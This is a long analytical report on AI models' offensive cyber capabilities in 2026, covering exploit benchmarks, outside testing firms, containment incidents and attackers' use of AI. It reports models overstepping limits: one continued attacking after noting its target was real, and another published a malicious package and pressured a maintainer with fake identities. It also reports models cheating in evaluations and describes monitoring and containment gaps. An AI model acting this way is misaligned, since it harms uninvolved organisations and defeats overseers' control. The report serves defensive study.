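The gap is still large when only that last step is compared. In July, leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 original flaws, or 49%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts their overall score at 76.2%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%. On the new flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Part of this gap may exist because the new flaws are harder. Lee and Brumley's test contains flaws that researchers knew or strongly suspected could give an attacker control, while OpenAI's newer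 set may include some that can't.

Other results show that the models do more than recall what they have memorized. During the test on new flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, using an approach that Lee had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

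Anthropic also tested its models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The flaws became public after the models' training data ended. With eight attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, stealing a simulated $35 million.

Shi and colleagues argue, however, that using only recent material delays the problem without solving it, because the next model's training data will include that material. Keeping a benchmark private, as XBOW does, makes leaks less likely but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

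### Defences, budgets and tests that become too easy

ExploitGym's 157 exploits were produced with standard defences off, which is the strongest reason for caution about that result. When Wang and colleagues ran the test with defences on, success rates fell substantially but not to zero. Chrome's users have such defences, so the lower rates are a better guide to their risk. ExploitBench's figures are more realistic in this respect, but they cover only one program.

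For both benchmarks, the developers switched off the models' own safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The results therefore overstate what a member of the public could do with a normal account, because the models would often refuse the same tasks.

A large token budget also raises scores. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and the institute expects it would get further with more. The institute estimates that an attempt of that size costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. Twenty hours of a professional's time, at the $60 an hour in the university study, would cost $1,200. Many attackers could afford 100 million tokens, so the scores aren't unrealistic, but they are a poor guide to what a defender would get from a quick, cheap scan.

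For some tests, the institute deliberately sets a low limit. It has a separate collection of shorter tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each one. It uses a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded that trend.

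These calculations limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task. With more, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. The test is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

Models can reach a benchmark's ceiling well below 100% because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score. Models also reach the ceiling of new tests quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench about four months after Lee and Brumley published it.

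Cheating can also distort a score. In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. ExploitGym uses its second model partly to catch this, by rejecting attempts that copy a published exploit or use an easier flaw.

### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend comes from an index that combines several of these tests with others. Its 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

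Epoch AI also explains why some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was about as capable as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The difference became clear once researchers tested the April version of Mythos Preview on harder benchmarks. Much of that version's lead comes from its results on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the British institute's networks and Anthropic's smart contract test.

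Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploitation, so the index is good evidence of a leap in exploiting flaws but poor evidence of a leap in finding them. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The closest was Anthropic's unpublished test on OSS-Fuzz projects, in which Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Mythos Preview failed about 40% less often, which suggests it is also better at finding flaws. But these results appear to come from the version of the test in which testers had picked places where they knew a crash was possible, so they don't show how well either model searches a whole project.

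The May scan of curl found one minor vulnerability. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. But curl's maintainers have published or announced 49 vulnerabilities since the scan, which weakens that argument.

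## Irregular's tests for AI laboratories and the incidents of summer 2026

Before AI laboratories release a new model, they want to know how well it could attack computers. Public benchmarks and government institutes provide some of this information, and laboratories also hire outside firms to run private tests. One such firm, Irregular in Tel Aviv, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. During some of its tests in 2026, models from all four laboratories broke into real organisations' systems.

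Dan Lahav, a former AI researcher at IBM, and Omer Nevo, who had worked at Google, founded Irregular in 2023 as Pattern Labs. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million. Few organisations have the skills for this work. In Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, Sundeep Bhimireddy of the AI startup Von names Apollo Research and the nonprofit METR as two others that do, and says that laboratories don't want to grade their own work. But the laboratories are Irregular's customers, which limits its independence in the same way as that of the six firms that check findings for Anthropic.

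### What Irregular measures

Irregular tests what AI models can do against prepared targets. According to The Indian Express, it typically instructs a model to carry out a cyberattack, tells it that it is in a safe testing environment, and asks it to do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into another machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information, called the flag.

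Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which a malicious employee at a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from its live database. The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The British institute's simulated networks don't test that last skill.

Irregular runs thousands of simulations or more before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, and tests the new model alongside a baseline. Suppose the baseline is the laboratory's previous model, and it reaches the target database in 2 of 100 attempts, while the new model reaches it in 40. The laboratory then has good reason to doubt that its old safeguards are still enough. Without the baseline, 40 successes might only mean that the scenario was easy.

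Some tests score how well the model attacks its target. Others give it an impossible task and score the techniques it tries. One advantage of these tests over benchmarks such as ExploitBench is that no model can complete them. But scoring a model's techniques takes more judgement than checking whether it has found the flag.

Irregular uses the scores to recommend safeguards, and the laboratory decides which to adopt and whether to release the model. Laboratories usually switch off some safeguards for the tests, especially classifiers, which block requests for things like malware. If a classifier stopped the attack, the test would show that the classifier worked but not what the model could do without it. Laboratories need to know both, because attackers may find ways around classifiers and some approved customers receive models with fewer of them.

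Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that tests run with the filters off are safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

### Break-ins at real organisations

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models in its internal tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own past tests. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by 24 July it had found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, the earliest from April. The six runs affected three organisations, and all involved Irregular's test environment. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

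The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website. In four runs the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It eventually noted in its reasoning in all four runs that the system was real, but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public Python registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The Indian Express reports that in one case the model chose not to pursue an attack. If it means this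 run, the description is too generous, because the model had already broken in.

Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI (2026) said Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data. Meta, which also learned of its case from Irregular, confirmed a similar breach but gave few details and promised a full account later. Google told reporters in September that Gemini had broken into three companies during tests in May and had stopped each time. Google had not disclosed this earlier because it believed the companies had suffered no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

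| Laboratory | How it found out | Public disclosure | Organisations its models broke into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | 3 |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | 1 |
| Meta | From Irregular, late July | First week of August | 1 |
| Google | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | 3 |

The last column totals eight, but there may be closer to five separate victims, because Irregular says different models attacked the same website.

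Only Anthropic said how many runs it had reviewed. It found six bad runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. For a firm that ran 5,000 simulations per release, a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean an average of one break-in every two releases.

Anthropic's total may also include many tests that gave the model little reason to look for targets elsewhere. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic has not fully explained which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs cover, and asks whether Anthropic can now confirm that there were no other incidents.

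### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular says all the disclosures concern one issue from a single test scenario. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but they missed this little-known website. The instructions included the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. The real website was so poorly protected that most frontier models could have broken in, so Irregular thinks the incident shows little about any particular model.

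This account fits the attacks on the company with the shared name, but not all of Anthropic's cases. Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and it mentions a shared name in only one of them. Their common factor was the internet connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that several incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

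The difference affects what should be fixed. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that four laboratories losing control of four models would concern what models can do, while one badly configured environment concerns how a supplier is managed. The configuration explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after noting that its target was real, when the research model stopped.

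Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models. The models may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and kept believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

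Irregular says the incidents were hard to notice because they usually happened hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary monitoring software looks for attacks, and nearly everything the model does in these tests is an attack. But Anthropic says that checking every possible internet connection before the tests could have revealed the problem sooner. That check doesn't require distinguishing permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests.

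Critics also object to how little Irregular has disclosed. Its report gives no dates or total number of incidents, and Woodward says that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record says that the report doesn't mention whether the affected organisations had been notified, but the version on Irregular's website says they were.

In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other customers were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It already knew about Google, which has since confirmed that Irregular informed it in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026). A testing firm may have to keep its customers' information confidential, but Irregular's August report also said that it had waited for public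 comments from all relevant customers, although Google had not yet commented.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability-disclosure firm Luta Security, criticises the whole field. She told The Indian Express that testing these models is a bit like the blind leading the blind, since even their makers don't fully know what they can do. She compared the work to "Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands". Nevo was more self-critical in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve* than his company was in its report. He said more research is needed on tools to prevent damage.

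### The AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it had switched off their classifiers. Closing an accidental internet connection would therefore not have prevented these actions.

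In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

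Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are far higher than Irregular's, but the runs were not independent, because some models found and reused accounts and files that earlier ones had left online. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

The design of the task probably contributed. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards forbidden solutions, which is a reason for caution about Irregular's impossible tasks. But task design can't be the whole explanation, because some models broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

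AISI announced three changes. It will restrict network access more finely and require a justification for any internet connection, monitor tests as they run so it can block forbidden actions, and check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

Woodward's complaints about Irregular apply much less to the institute, which named the models, counted the actions, gave the dates and said it planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic is planning one too.

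### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review found suspicious runs. It also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted its internal and external cyber evaluations under new rules. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It also cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

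Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same rules. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task has a solution. A monitor must track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model leaves the permitted area.

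The rules also change how testers write instructions. If testers write "You do not have internet access" and this is false, a model may conclude that any website it reaches must be part of the simulation. The order "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if someone has configured the environment badly. This improvement is easy to make but depends on the model obeying, so the monitor and the isolated environment are there in case it doesn't.

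Anthropic had previously monitored only some high-risk tests as they ran, and otherwise reviewed samples of the records afterwards. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, warning that detecting problems after the fact "will not be enough".

### Whether realistic tests need internet access

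Lahav argues that testers can measure a model properly only under conditions close to those of a real attack. Real attackers use the internet to look up information, download tools and study their targets. A model tested without internet access may score too low, and a laboratory that trusts the score may release the model with weak safeguards.

Others regard a sealed environment as the minimum. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) notes that technology firms have run dangerous software in isolated environments for a generation. In the same article, Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber says it is too late to go back, because testers are already putting models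 online, intentionally or not.

Irregular asks for controlled access, and Anthropic allows exceptions where testers can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area, so they disagree mainly about whether anyone can do that yet. The evidence from summer 2026 is discouraging. The British institute learned of its incident from general security monitoring three days after the first unauthorised action, and two of the companies that Claude broke into learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

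Many tests might need only a copy of the useful parts of the internet instead of live access. The institute's models needed tools, which testers can put inside the simulated network beforehand. Testers would sometimes leave out a tool that a model needs, which would make its score too low, but they can add the tool and run the test again. Live access puts the risk on outside companies and volunteer maintainers who never agreed to take part.

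## How the same capability helps attackers

Finding a flaw protects people only if the fix reaches them before an attacker uses the flaw. An attacker may find the same flaw independently while the maintainer is still working on a fix, or learn of it from the patch and attack people who haven't installed the update. AI models make both easier, because a model that can find a flaw for a browser's developers can also find it for a criminal.

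### When someone else finds the flaw first

This example uses invented numbers to show how much the delay matters. Suppose attackers rediscover a flaw at a constant rate of r a month, and the fix takes T months to reach users. The risk that an attacker finds the flaw before the fix arrives is 1 − e^(−rT). With r = 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance each month, that risk is 26% if the fix takes three months and 5% if it takes two weeks. If better models tripled r to 0.3, the fix would have to arrive within one month to keep the risk at 26%.

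The older estimate of 5.7% rediscovery a year means an r of about 0.005 a month. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a three-month delay is only 1.5%, so a 90-day wait looked safe. Anthropic has seen more rediscovery since, but an r of 0.1 is not an estimate for 2026. A single rate for all flaws is also unrealistic. Several people may find a shallow flaw in a popular program within weeks, while an obscure one could stay hidden for another 20 years.

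Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to servers remotely. In the August 2026 notes to *release 10.5*, its developers report "a number of cases" in which AI tools identified a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently. They infer that attackers, who wouldn't report such bugs, can probably find them too. For now they are releasing fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version. According to Hackaday (2026), they repeated the remark in the notes to version 10.6p2.

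This is good evidence that rediscovery happens, but it is little help in estimating how often. The developers give no count, and they know only about the people who reported the bugs. OpenSSH also gets far more scrutiny than most software, so its flaws are probably more likely than average to be found twice.

### From patch to exploit

Specialists used to need days or weeks to work out a flaw from its patch, which gave users time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch.

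Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how far Anthropic's models shorten that time. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. All 21 let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain full control of it. The models received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the program before and after the patch, output from tools that compare the two, and Microsoft's short public advisory. They had no source code or internet access. Each model made three attempts per flaw on a live copy of Windows Server 2025, with Anthropic's safeguards switched off.

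Claude Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours and for about $2,200. It turned eight of them into full exploit chains, which give an ordinary user complete control. These cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 caused crashes with 15 flaws but did not complete any exploit chains.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of the 14 and built a full exploit chain for one rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues suggest Microsoft may need to recalibrate its ratings, which assume human attackers. But they don't say how many of the eight chains came from these 14 flaws. If only one did, the other seven came from the seven flaws Microsoft rated more likely to be exploited, and its ratings predicted the full exploits well.

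The second test used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mozilla's code is open, so anyone can read a fix before the new version ships. The median gap for these patches was 19 days. Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before users could install the fix. But the test ran the engine on its own, and a real attacker would still have had to escape Firefox's sandbox.

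Spies already exploit the delay between a flaw being fixed in public code and the fix reaching users. Four espionage groups adopted an attack kit called BlueMoon in late August and early September, according to research by the security firm Proofpoint, summarised in CyberExperts (2026). The kit used two flaws that developers had fixed in Chrome's public code weeks before users received the repaired browser.

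Xiao and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview fully exploited eight of 21 Windows flaws, all of which require an attacker to be on the machine already, and the Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Access to Mythos Preview was also restricted. But even a much slower attacker could have an exploit ready before many companies install the patch. Windows Autopatch, which is fast by corporate standards, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

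A flaw that only defenders would have found does no harm until a patch or an advisory draws attention to it. People who update at once are then safer, but people who don't may be worse off than if the defenders had never looked.

An AI agent from the firm Hacktron discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Nobody can tell from the attacks whether the attackers would have found the flaw without the disclosure. If they would have, BeyondTrust's customers were lucky that Hacktron found it first.

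Details of a flaw sometimes become public before the patch. AI helped find two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The official fix came out on 21 October, but a video of an attack and an early copy of the repaired code were already public, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that attackers were using the flaws several days before the patch.

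### What Google and the FBI have documented

Laboratory tests show what attackers could do with these models, and Google's threat analysts, who investigate real intrusions, have described how some attackers used them in 2026.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a user's password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale. Google warned the vendor and may have stopped the attack, though SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them.

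Google's analysts have "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Their published evidence is mostly the style of the script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is convincing evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. The type of flaw is consistent with a model having found it, because a programmer had written a faulty exception into the login rules, and models are better than fuzzers at noticing such logic errors.

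State-linked groups were using AI for similar work. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known CVEs and check exploits for them. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a network security expert so that it would help look for flaws in routers.

By November, at least one operation no longer needed a person to turn a patch into an attack. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Google found software on the server called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. It compared popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, then drafted and launched an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

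Google has not said who ran the operation or how many organisations it affected. As NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out, Google also hasn't established that the stolen data came from an exploit the software wrote. The discovery therefore proves that someone built and used such a system, which was labelled a pilot in its settings, but not that it worked well.

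In July, a developer published ARTEX, a free hacking kit intended for authorised testing. According to the FBI, attackers have used it since at least August, and some went from choosing a target to gaining administrator access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, they took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The FBI warned in November that the kit lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

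These tools produce a lot of traffic that defenders can detect, and the models sometimes invent targets that don't exist. After the PHP patch, people posted hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work, but defenders still had to check them. Attackers mostly use existing methods. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that they still go after known, unfixed problems, only much faster and on a larger scale.

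### How many flaws attackers exploit

Attackers would probably be exploiting many more flaws if AI had given them a large advantage. By mid-November 2026, about 95,000 vulnerabilities had received CVEs that year, but CISA had added only 217 flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, according to an executive at the software company Ivanti quoted by Krebs on Security. That is about one addition for every 440 new CVEs, and some of the 217 may be older flaws.

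In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's broader list in the first half of the year, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of CVEs grew by 45% over the same period. Google found a faster rise in exploited flaws, counting 141 through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month (Google, to August) | 10.5 | 18 |
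| Exploited zero-days per month (Google, to August) | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication (VulnCheck, first half) | 194 | about 200 |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck, first half of 2026) | 120 days | 80 days |
| Share exploited by the day of publication (VulnCheck, first half of 2026) | 28.9% | 23.4% |

By Google's figures, exploited N-days rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month, which accounts for some 60% of the total increase. Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to search for new flaws. Zero-days rose much less, and August alone had 22, compared with an average of about nine a month over the previous seven months.

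One month with 22 zero-days doesn't establish a trend, because counts that small can swing with vendors' release schedules or a burst of attacks, as Google warns in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). In the same article, Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says the modest growth in zero-day attacks could mean either that AI isn't yet good enough at finding important new flaws or that attackers are using it successfully and nobody has noticed. He considers the second less likely because so many researchers are looking.

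Garrity also checked whether attackers favour flaws that AI found. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. He compares this with an overall rate of 1.4% and concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited. But the 1.4% is the number of all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, divided by the number of new CVEs. Only about 200 of roughly 35,000 new CVEs, or 0.6%, were exploited within a month. Compared with that rate, attackers may use AI-found flaws more often than others. One possible reason is that researchers point AI at important software, whose flaws are also the most useful to attackers.

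Garrity's data end in June, before ARTEX appeared, so they can't rule out a later effect. CISA's list may have grown faster since then. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 82 entries for the first half of the year. If that figure and the 217 both count additions to the list, the pace rose from about 14 a month to about 31. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), an industry column, put CVEs 114% and exploits 70% above their 2025 totals, but didn't define an exploit. The available figures suggest that exploitation rose substantially in 2026, though less than disclosure did.

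### What the lists leave out

For the first half of 2026, CISA listed 82 exploited flaws, Flashpoint 239 and VulnCheck 495. The counts differ partly because each list has its own rules. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Garrity explained that CISA concentrates on technology that large organisations use widely. It mostly leaves out add-ons for the website software WordPress, and it often leaves out devices that their makers no longer support. VulnCheck also runs vulnerable computers to see who attacks them. Attackers used 61 of the flaws from the first half of the year against these machines, and only 12 of those were on CISA's list.

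No list can include an attack that nobody has detected. Help Net Security's *Week in review* reports that a group with suspected links to China exploited a flaw in VMware's vCenter, which manages virtual computers, for more than two months before a fix came out. The flaw was missing from every count until someone discovered the attacks. Better detection raises the counts even if attackers do nothing new. Garrity thinks attackers are probably moving faster, but he allows that earlier detection could explain some of the drop from 120 to 80 days.

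The lists also count flaws rather than victims. A flaw that spies used once and a flaw that criminals used on 100,000 machines each count as one. If AI helps attackers use the same 200 flaws against ten times as many companies, the total stays the same. Break-ins with stolen passwords don't appear, and neither do most flaws in a company's own website. The lists therefore miss much of what AI attack kits do, so a short KEV list is poor evidence that AI has made little difference to attacks.

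### Palo Alto Networks' forecast

In May, Palo Alto Networks estimated that organisations had three to five months before attackers broadly gained the capabilities of frontier cyber models, Axios reported. That would have been between mid-August and mid-October.

Attacks using AI became more common around then. The first known ARTEX intrusions date from August. Late that month, attackers exploited two flaws in software that offices use to manage printers. Researchers had used AI to build working attacks within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a security firm saw one attacker hitting hundreds of organisations, probably using AI. Google found exploit_agent in the following months.

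But the forecast was about frontier capabilities, and there is much less evidence that attackers broadly have those. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models. Google says the kits can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 did far worse than Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, and newer Chinese models such as Kimi K3 are still behind the best American ones.

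Some attackers do get access to better models. Google describes underground shops that sell access to frontier models, often through accounts stolen from companies, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. In some cases, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in one day. The exploit_agent software was also connected to several frontier models. So the company that made the forecast was roughly right about when AI would make attacks faster and easier, but probably too early about when attackers in general would be able to do what Mythos Preview does. It never defined "broadly", which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, and it sells protection against the threat it predicted.

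### Who gains in the short and long run

Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects attackers to benefit first. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) argues that developers will eventually use AI to find flaws as a routine part of writing software, making code harder to exploit than ever. Until then, he sees a "critical window of risk". The main reason to agree with him is that AI has sped up finding and exploiting flaws far more than repairing them and installing the patches. An attacker also needs only one unpatched machine.

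Garrity thinks that giving defenders the strongest models is more likely to help them than attackers, even now. Defenders usually have the source code and, for now, better access to the best models, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Garrity also suspects that attackers are short of people. They already know which products they want to attack and return to them repeatedly, so thousands of additional flaws may be of little use to them.

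That argument was stronger in June than it is now. If attackers are short of people, a kit that lets a beginner run several attacks at once helps them more than new zero-days would. Such kits would also explain how attacks could grow quickly while the number of exploited flaws grows slowly.

In the long run, defenders could win by removing flaws faster than programmers add them. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting critical parts of programs in languages that prevent memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. Both would help even users who are slow to install patches. But companies are also adding new software quickly. Google counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related products in 2026, half of them in tools for coordinating AI agents. Garrity considers these products a bigger danger to companies than the models that search for flaws,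 because companies connect them to sensitive systems before the products are secure.

Faster patching would reduce the danger in the meantime, and governments are asking for it. India's cybersecurity agency wants organisations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix an OpenSSH flaw in November. But a company that skips tests to stay ahead of attackers may cause an outage like the one on 12 and 13 November, when Microsoft 365 failed for about 80% of its customers because of a bug in a July update that appeared only under heavy load.

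Some machines will never get a patch. Cyberattacks in October hit refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Hindustan Times reported that Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said most of the controllers that failed were too old to get updates. Owners can disconnect or replace such machines, but finding more flaws in them mainly helps attackers.

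## Who is allowed to use the strongest models

Garrity's view that strong models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on keeping attackers from using those models. In April 2026, Anthropic did this by not selling Claude Mythos Preview to the public. By December, anyone could buy a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview, and the laboratories used automatic safeguards and background checks to control what each customer could do with it.

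### From 50 partners to open applications

Anthropic said at launch that Project Glasswing was starting with roughly 50 organisations because the company still needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Security professionals whose work these safeguards blocked could apply to the separate Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed them for approved users.

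On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and maintainers of code that many other organisations use. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a model to be released to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

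One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the upgrade that Glasswing partners received, but stricter classifiers. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request. A week seems a short time to solve what Anthropic had just called a major challenge, though the company said it had been improving the classifiers for months.

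On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program and opened the Mythos models to anyone who passes its checks. In November, it released Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, and Mythos 5.2. Users must apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), however, companies on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through the code scanner Claude Security without joining the programme.

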